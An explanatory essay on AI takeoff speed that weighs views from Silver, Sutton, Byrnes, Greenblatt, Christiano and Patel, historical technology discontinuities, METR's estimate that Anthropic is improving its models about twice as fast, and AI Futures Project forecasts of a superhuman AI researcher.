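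Silver and Sutton largely accept the separate objection that real feedback is slow. They note that a drug designed by AI would still need real-world trials, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. The delays would have little effect if an AI system could improve itself using only computers, and much more if it needed new factories or laboratory results.

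Simulation offers a way around the delay. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and the AI researcher Khurram Javed, the investor Sonya Huang pointed out that some newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulators. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and repair them, probably several times. On this account, a simulator can speed up training in a slow field, but only once it is accurate. A forecaster should therefore add the estimated time to build an accurate simulator to the training time.

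Sutton and Javed want agents to learn their own simulators from experience and correct them when they are wrong. Sutton overstated the gap when he said that nobody in the field had yet learned a model of the world and then planned with it. His own paper with Silver cites a 2019 system that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi this way. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. If they are right that this ability is missing, progress in the slow fields will require more than additional training.

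### Silver and Sutton in 2026

Silver is now trying to build AI without human data. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would use no pretraining or imitation and would discover everything from motor skills to science by acting in an environment built to teach it.

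Silver told WIRED in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that he expects the attempt to reach superintelligence through language models to fail. He compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

The history of Go only partly supports this view. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. Human data may have weakened Master somewhat, but Master still played far above human level. Companies that start with a language model and then apply RL are following a route similar to Master's.

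Starting from nothing is also easier in Go than in mathematics or programming. When two copies of a program play each other, one wins however badly both play, so the program can learn even from random games. Random attempts to write a proof or a useful program almost always fail, and an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. AlphaProof began with human proofs. Ineffable would have to design its world so that an untrained agent sometimes succeeds and the tasks get harder at the right pace. If that takes years, the first broadly superhuman agents will probably come from companies that kept using human data.

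Sutton and Javed have a somewhat different objection to current AI, which is that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it. They don't object to giving a model knowledge beforehand. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked. Sutton also called synthetic data a big mistake, because the world is vastly more complicated than any program people could write to imitate it. He therefore seems to disagree with Silver, whose agent is supposed to learn in a constructed world.

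Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed thinks this is possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. Sutton hopes for much better continual learning within the next couple of years.

Sutton has also become less confident in present methods, or at least more outspoken about their weaknesses. In the 2025 paper, he and Silver wrote that existing technology was a good enough foundation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas". The 2025 paper's view implies that superhuman skill should spread from field to field as companies find better rewards and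 build better simulators. But if Sutton's later judgement is right, progress in the harder fields must wait for an invention whose date is much less predictable.

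## The view that a new learning method would cause a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Sutton that AI needs fundamentally new ideas, but expects their effect to be much more sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a small group will discover a learning method very different from today's language models. AI built on it would then go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, an explosive rise known in slang as "foom". By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

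### The argument in four steps

Byrnes first argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, citing the human brain as evidence. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns everything from vision to scientific reasoning. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that a powerful algorithm has yet to be discovered.

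The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but it is less certain that nobody has found it. One commenter on the post cited neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. Another, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a deeper brain region, thought that language models already do roughly what the cortex does and mainly lack counterparts to the regions beneath it. In that case, the missing piece could be an addition that improves existing models rather than replacing them.

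Byrnes next claims that language models lack this core and cannot acquire it through more data, RL or extra software. He doesn't defend this claim in the post, but he illustrates it with examples. People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, learning each part of the job as they go, and in 2025 no AI could come close to doing so alone. If AI had to run a restaurant, Byrnes expects that language-model researchers would collect files from many successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant for practice, neither of which human owners have needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed objections in the comments, replied that the difference hardly matters if AI can do this preparation quickly and cheaply.

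Events since 2025 have made this claim harder to defend. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures, so they can go beyond recorded human knowledge where a program can check the results. But a program can't check how well a company is run, so the proofs are only indirect evidence of whether AI systems could run one.

Byrnes also thinks the new method would need very little computing power. He guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten or so specialised AI chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

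Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff mainly because he thinks little research will be needed to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of work, whereas in the *AI 2027* scenario the same progress with language models takes millions. The new method might even make all of this progress in a single training run, so that it would first impress people in the same week that it became superintelligent.

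### Why imitation makes progress visible

Language models became useful early because they could imitate human writing. A model that has read millions of business letters can write a passable one long before it can run a business. Companies sold such abilities while they built larger models, so the public could watch AI improve from year to year. Byrnes, like those who expect a human-data cap, thinks progress gets much harder near the level of existing human knowledge.

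A brain-like system would not get this early boost. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which began with random moves and improved from there. He does expect it to learn from people, but like a student who says "huh?" when a sentence makes no sense instead of repeating it. Children can even create a grammatical language without having grown up with one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever do the same.

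Language models make the early stages of a new method even harder to notice. They can already do a lot, and the method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. That would require it to use language and do original intellectual work. Byrnes argues that any flaw that could keep the method from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from getting that far, so most of the research will be over by the time anyone is impressed. His figure of 30 person-years covers only the work after that point, which may follow decades of obscure research.

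This argument weakens as language models improve. A new method then has to be closer to superintelligence before anyone notices it, but the jump from the best existing AI to the new kind also shrinks. If language models could already do most expert work, a method that overtook them would change the world less suddenly than it would have in 2020.

Byrnes adds that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. Researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once they understood the brain's basic algorithm. Language models improved through a long series of algorithmic advances, but Byrnes argues in a July 2026 note that people exaggerate this somewhat. He says the real gains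 came from features of language models that the new method would not share, such as dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power.

### The Go analogy

Greenblatt objected that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He also pointed out that imitation and human rules of thumb had produced Go programs not much worse than people. Byrnes answered by comparing language models to those older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. The older programs played respectably and improved slowly, and extrapolating their progress would not have predicted AlphaGo. Language models are likewise within the human range in many respects, and their steady improvement may be a poor guide to how fast a different method would overtake them.

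Byrnes calls the analogy imperfect, and it supports his critics. Greenblatt noted that it implies language models will automate a substantial share of human work first, and that the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people. That is very different from a small group succeeding with a few chips. AlphaGo is also a poor example of a method without imitation, because the original version began by learning from human games.

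### Could the new method arrive in stages?

Greenblatt expects developers to mix the new method with imitation in much the same way. An early version that learned poorly on its own might still do useful work after training on a lot of human text, so weaker versions would come into use first and the takeoff would be smoother.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. The module would probably get in the way of her understanding him. Byrnes accepts that learning to predict Bob would help her, provided she could tell her predictions from her own opinions. He also pointed out that a mixture no better than a language model would not count against his claim, which concerns only progress beyond language models.

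Greenblatt answered that imitation need not be so crude. Language models that train on random code from the internet get better at many other tasks, and developers only need to find some way to use human data. His position seems stronger here, because companies already combine imitation with RL and would have good reason to try the same with a new algorithm. Takeoff would still be sudden only if all such mixtures did no better than language models until the method was nearly finished.

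Another commenter doubted that the last stretch of research would be short. Evolution changes brains in small steps and keeps the changes that help, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers might build an impressive system with only a few and then spend years finding the rest.

Another commenter replied that people who copy a finished machine don't have to add its parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually, but a copy of a modern one may not run at all until the last part is in place. Byrnes accepts that the new method will work badly before it works well, but he expects this phase to come before the method can do anything that language models can't.

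Takeoff speed also depends on how much computing power the first impressive version needs. Greenblatt estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that a tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Improving from 2 standard deviations above the median human player, which is skilled, to 7.5, which is strongly superhuman, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI at the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much.

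If Byrnes is right that a human-level system needs one graphics card, a large company could immediately supply 40,000 cards. If the first version needs a whole data centre, as Greenblatt expects, nobody could scale it up 40,000-fold, and progress would have to wait for more efficient algorithms.

Greenblatt also expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had anticipated this objection. He expected language models to help researchers only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do, and said that even if the models found the new method by themselves, he would worry just as much about what came next.

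The comparison with search engines was easier to defend in 2025. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize, to show that a valuable problem can stay unsolved for a long time. AI has since begun to solve famous mathematical problems, and it might also help find a learning algorithm.

Greenblatt gave lower odds to more extreme versions of the claim. He put about 3% on a small team with fewer than 32 top AI chips going from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. He put about 10% on a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and about 20% on such an advance at any time before superintelligence. So doubting the small-team scenario is not a reason to dismiss a sudden jump at a large company.

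### How often technology jumps

The history of other technologies gives a starting point for such odds. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the machine came 95 years early. The investigation calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

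A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, caused jumps that were both large and robust. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump.

Jumps occurred at an average rate of about one per thousand years in each trend, which would give a 2.5% chance of one over 25 years. This is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers chose cases they thought likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 of 50 technologies would show a large and robust jump, and suggests that even this may be too many.

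The study covered two AI trends, and neither had a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. But ten years is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. If AI would normally take six years to go from human level to superintelligence, a method that did it overnight would count as a jump of only six years. The study is good evidence that century-sized jumps are rare, but much weaker evidence about jumps of the size that would matter in AI.

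The type of measure made a large difference, as the counts by AI Impacts show:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

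Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Companies mainly try to make AI useful, and the table suggests that jumps in overall usefulness are uncommon, though six trends is a small sample.

The intercontinental missile shows how a jump like the one Byrnes predicts could still happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must already be travelling extremely fast to cross the Atlantic. Rockets could improve for years without affecting the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean. When they became able to cross it in 1957, the record rose to about 10,000 knots, some 500 years ahead of the trend. A new learning method might also improve in obscurity until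 it passed language models. Grace adds that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

Grace also found that jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time. If a new method did cause a jump in AI, forecasters should therefore also expect faster progress afterwards, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

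### Christiano's case for a worse version first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gives a general reason to expect gradual progress. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate about the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of AI come first but denied that they must have much effect. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI techniques yet broke the trend in Go, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but are nowhere near a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had argued in the essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every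 version of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to an ape's brain still produced a huge range of new skills, so AI developers might come across a similar change.

The figures from AI Impacts support Christiano's general point, because jumps were rarest in the measures that people try hardest to improve. They can't show whether intelligence is an exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave about a one-third chance to a fast takeoff, as measured by economic output. A later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, raises this to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability is for cases close to the boundary of the definition, with less than 10% for the most abrupt scenarios.

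### Why takeoff could be both later and faster

In Byrnes's view, the date of takeoff depends on when someone has the right idea, which in 2025 he thought would probably take 5 to 25 years. Its speed depends on how much work remains after that, which may be little even if the idea was very hard to find.

Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from Bostrom, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027*, the difficulty rises steeply, but automated researchers make the effort rise even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once the new method starts to work, so takeoff would be fast even if the effort stayed the same, and faster still if AI improved itself.

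A long wait could make the takeoff even faster. Byrnes expects researchers to make the method efficient while it is still a curiosity, because nobody wants to wait a year for each experiment. By the time it becomes impressive, they would already know how to run it on many chips at once.

The length of the takeoff depends heavily on Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years. Suppose, for example, that 300 researchers turn to the method once it looks promising. They would finish 30 person-years of work in about five weeks. If 15 of the 20 hypothetical innovations were still missing and each took 200 person-years, they would need ten years. But if AI could by then do the work of 30,000 researchers, this would also take about five weeks, or longer if the experiments took longer. Even a forecaster who thinks Byrnes's figure is far too low could therefore expect a fast takeoff if the method arrives after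 language models have learned to do research. These automated researchers might also find the method themselves, so it need not arrive late.

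## The view that current training will automate AI research first

Some forecasters think AI research can take off before anyone finds a better learning method. In their view, pretraining plus RL only has to produce systems that can do AI research, even if those systems don't learn as humans do. They can then find whatever is missing, perhaps including a method like the one Byrnes describes. The AI Futures Project holds this view, and Dwarkesh Patel has held it since November 2026.

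### Research with a score

Much of AI research has a measurable target. To test a change to pretraining, a researcher trains two models on the same computing budget, one with the change and one without. The better model is the one with the lower loss on text that neither was trained on. No expert has to judge the result, and a program can run the comparison thousands of times.

Suppose automated researchers try 1,000 small changes and 50 of them work, each cutting the compute needed for a given loss by 2%. If the savings combine without interfering, the new recipe needs 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the original compute, even though none of the 50 ideas was a breakthrough. Some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, so the researchers would also need expensive tests at full size.

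Held-out loss doesn't measure everything that AI lacks. A model can get better at predicting text and still be unable to pick up a job the way a new employee does. To fix that, automated researchers would need a test, such as how much an agent improves at an unfamiliar task over a week of practice. A program could score this too, but each result would take at least a week. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers can measure the missing abilities reasonably quickly.

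If they do, AI progress could reinforce itself without new hardware, because better AI would find better algorithms, which would make still better AI. Forecasters call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the plan was hopeless. Patel pointed out that AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need special training for every program they might use. Patel reasoned that this spending was pointless if models would soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence was not close if they wouldn't.

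One of Patel's examples came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said developers could easily train a model for that. Patel instead concluded that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task in each laboratory.

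People who expected a takeoff within five years answered that RL only had to produce an automated researcher, and a million copies of it could then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel compared this to losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. Humans had been working on the problem for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it.

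Patel also argued that companies wouldn't bother teaching models to make PowerPoint slides if they expected to automate AI research soon. This argument was weaker, since a company that expects to automate research in two years still has to earn money until then. At the time, he expected human-like AI within a decade or two and thought AI would not have automated all knowledge work by 2030.

Eleven months later he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. His opinion of the models' ability to learn had changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argued that they lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. But he no longer assumed that a system needs those abilities to do the research that would supply them.

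Patel was persuaded most by AI's results in mathematics. AI had solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from distant fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved these problems without doing either, and that AI research needs those abilities even less. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so settling a long list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can use that recipe even if nobody fully understands it.

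Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many of its inventors had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could speed up training and carry information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from what people already knew. A tireless system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it then.

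The example is persuasive evidence that automated researchers could improve existing methods, although discoveries tend to look easier in hindsight. It is weaker evidence that they could develop human-like learning. If that also turns out to be a combination of known ideas, they have a good chance of finding it. But if Byrnes is right that it depends on an algorithm nobody has discovered, they could spend years making language models much better without getting any closer to it.

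Patel also cites figures from the companies. From the start of summer to the end of August 2026, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, but not how much faster their models improve as a result.

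### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Its staff had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff did the work, and that they also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

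METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most sets of assumptions fit the data about equally well.

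METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

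Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

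Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

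### Other explanations for the doubling

METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later increase, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, responded to the METR report with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with RL to reason at length. Nobody credited AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from RL a year later.

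This would explain why each company sped up about twofold, and why the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. It fits less well with METR's judgement that most of the current acceleration comes from AI, but METR's reasons are among the parts that aren't public.

Part of the increase could also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump with no lasting change, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

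A lasting acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems likely, though it could be well below twofold. How much of it AI caused is much less certain. Most of these explanations would also bring the date of powerful AI forward, since they too imply that models are improving faster than before. Which explanation is right matters more for takeoff, because a one-time gain from RL would leave progress faster but fairly steady, whereas gains from automated research could keep growing as the AI improves.

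### From a speedup to a date

The AI Futures Project turned METR's estimates into a forecast within a week. It calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. METR's figures give a similar result of 1.72, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72.

The project had forecast much less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, estimated when AI would reach an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. At that point the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

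months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the Automated Coder would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Halstead gave January 2029, and Lifland gave January 2030.

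In November the group tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | What it extends into the future | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speedups that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
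| Uplift per ECI point | The growing research speedup from each extra point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Self-reinforcing software progress, if it happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The range is narrow partly because several of the methods use Anthropic's figures. An unusual year at Anthropic, or staff who overestimate their own speedup, would shift more than one date in the same direction. The first three methods may also be too cautious, because they leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier.

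The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible histories, each with different assumptions about how quickly AI improves and how much it helps researchers. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in them. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly in those histories than in most of the others.

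The group has doubts about this model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. The group looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions, called its analysis highly preliminary, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. The February date therefore comes from histories to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting the histories that match a single measurement won't necessarily correct it.

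A result this surprising should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speedup this large and thinks METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 20% of the time when the real speedup was small, the forecaster should be only 11% confident that it is large. If METR would make that mistake just 5% of the time, the forecaster should be 33% confident. A forecaster who had expected more acceleration would end up much more confident. Mowshowitz, for example, was not surprised, and noted that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

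The group combined all of this with its members' judgement to reach a final forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given only even odds of SAR before 2029.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for gradual progress, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow down. Ege Erdil still gives much lower odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

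### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, argues that the doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she infers the speed of the researchers from the overall pace.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If a is the rate of progress from algorithms and c the rate from compute, the total is a + c. AI has not made compute grow faster, so algorithms must supply the whole increase:

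new rate from algorithms = 2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

Algorithmic progress must now be three times as fast if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast with the same experimental compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They have also been using up the easier ideas more quickly for several months, so they may now have to work about ten times as fast.

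Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would help more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in each other's way.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With the AI Futures Project's speedup of 1.7 instead of 2, the same steps give roughly four to six before allowing for harder ideas. If researchers' work mattered only half as much as experimental compute, Cotra's range of 2–3 would imply a speedup of 8 to 27.

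Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12x in informal polls, close to Cotra's figure of 10x. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing. Employees may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most.

Cotra's argument implies that the speed of takeoff depends on whether AI's usefulness to researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress would slow down again if AI stopped getting more useful, because researchers would need an ever larger speedup just to keep the new pace. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. People also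 disagree about how much a shortage of good training data would slow automated researchers.

### The limit to well-specified tasks

METR's doubling applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it is also unclear how far the result applies to complex work outside the laboratory.

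This limit weakens a forecast of SAR less than a forecast of TED-AI, because so much of AI research can be scored. But a SAR must also decide which problems are worth working on and what to try after an experiment fails. It may take months to find out whether those decisions were right, and a benchmark of short, gradable tasks measures little of the ability to make them.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In the typical history the AI Futures Project kept, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Both could be true, because a system might choose experiments well and still need people to keep a long project on course. But if AI at Anthropic was still mainly helping human researchers in October, February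 2027 is probably too early for a SAR, and the simpler extrapolations to late 2027 or 2028 are easier to believe.

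## How fast AI has passed through the human range

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume that AI will keep improving at least as fast once it reaches the level of the best people. If the supply of human data limits progress, as the catch-up argument implies, progress should slow near that level. AI has already passed the best people in several fields, so we can compare how fast it improved below, around and above their level.

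### Games and image recognition

Some people expected AI to cross the human range almost at once. On a scale from mice to people, the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks tiny, so an AI that improved steadily might cross it within a year. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he found this argument convincing.

The history of games looks quite different. AI Impacts estimated when programs first matched a human beginner and when they overtook the best players. The table combines its estimates for chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) with figures by Korzekwa (2020) for StarCraft, a fast strategy video game.

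| Game | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to superhuman | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018) | More than 2 years |

Chess programs improved at nearly the same pace above human level as below it. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and a program of 1957 probably played at that level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating before or since, which works out to a gain of about 43 points a year from 1957. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year from 2006.

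These rates are rough. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the 1957 rating, and people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents. The date of the crossing is also debatable, because the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Chess is a weak test of the human-data cap. For most of this period, chess programs relied on search and hand-written rules, so a shortage of human games to imitate would not have held them back. Their history shows that human level is not a natural barrier, but a system trained on human text might still slow down there.

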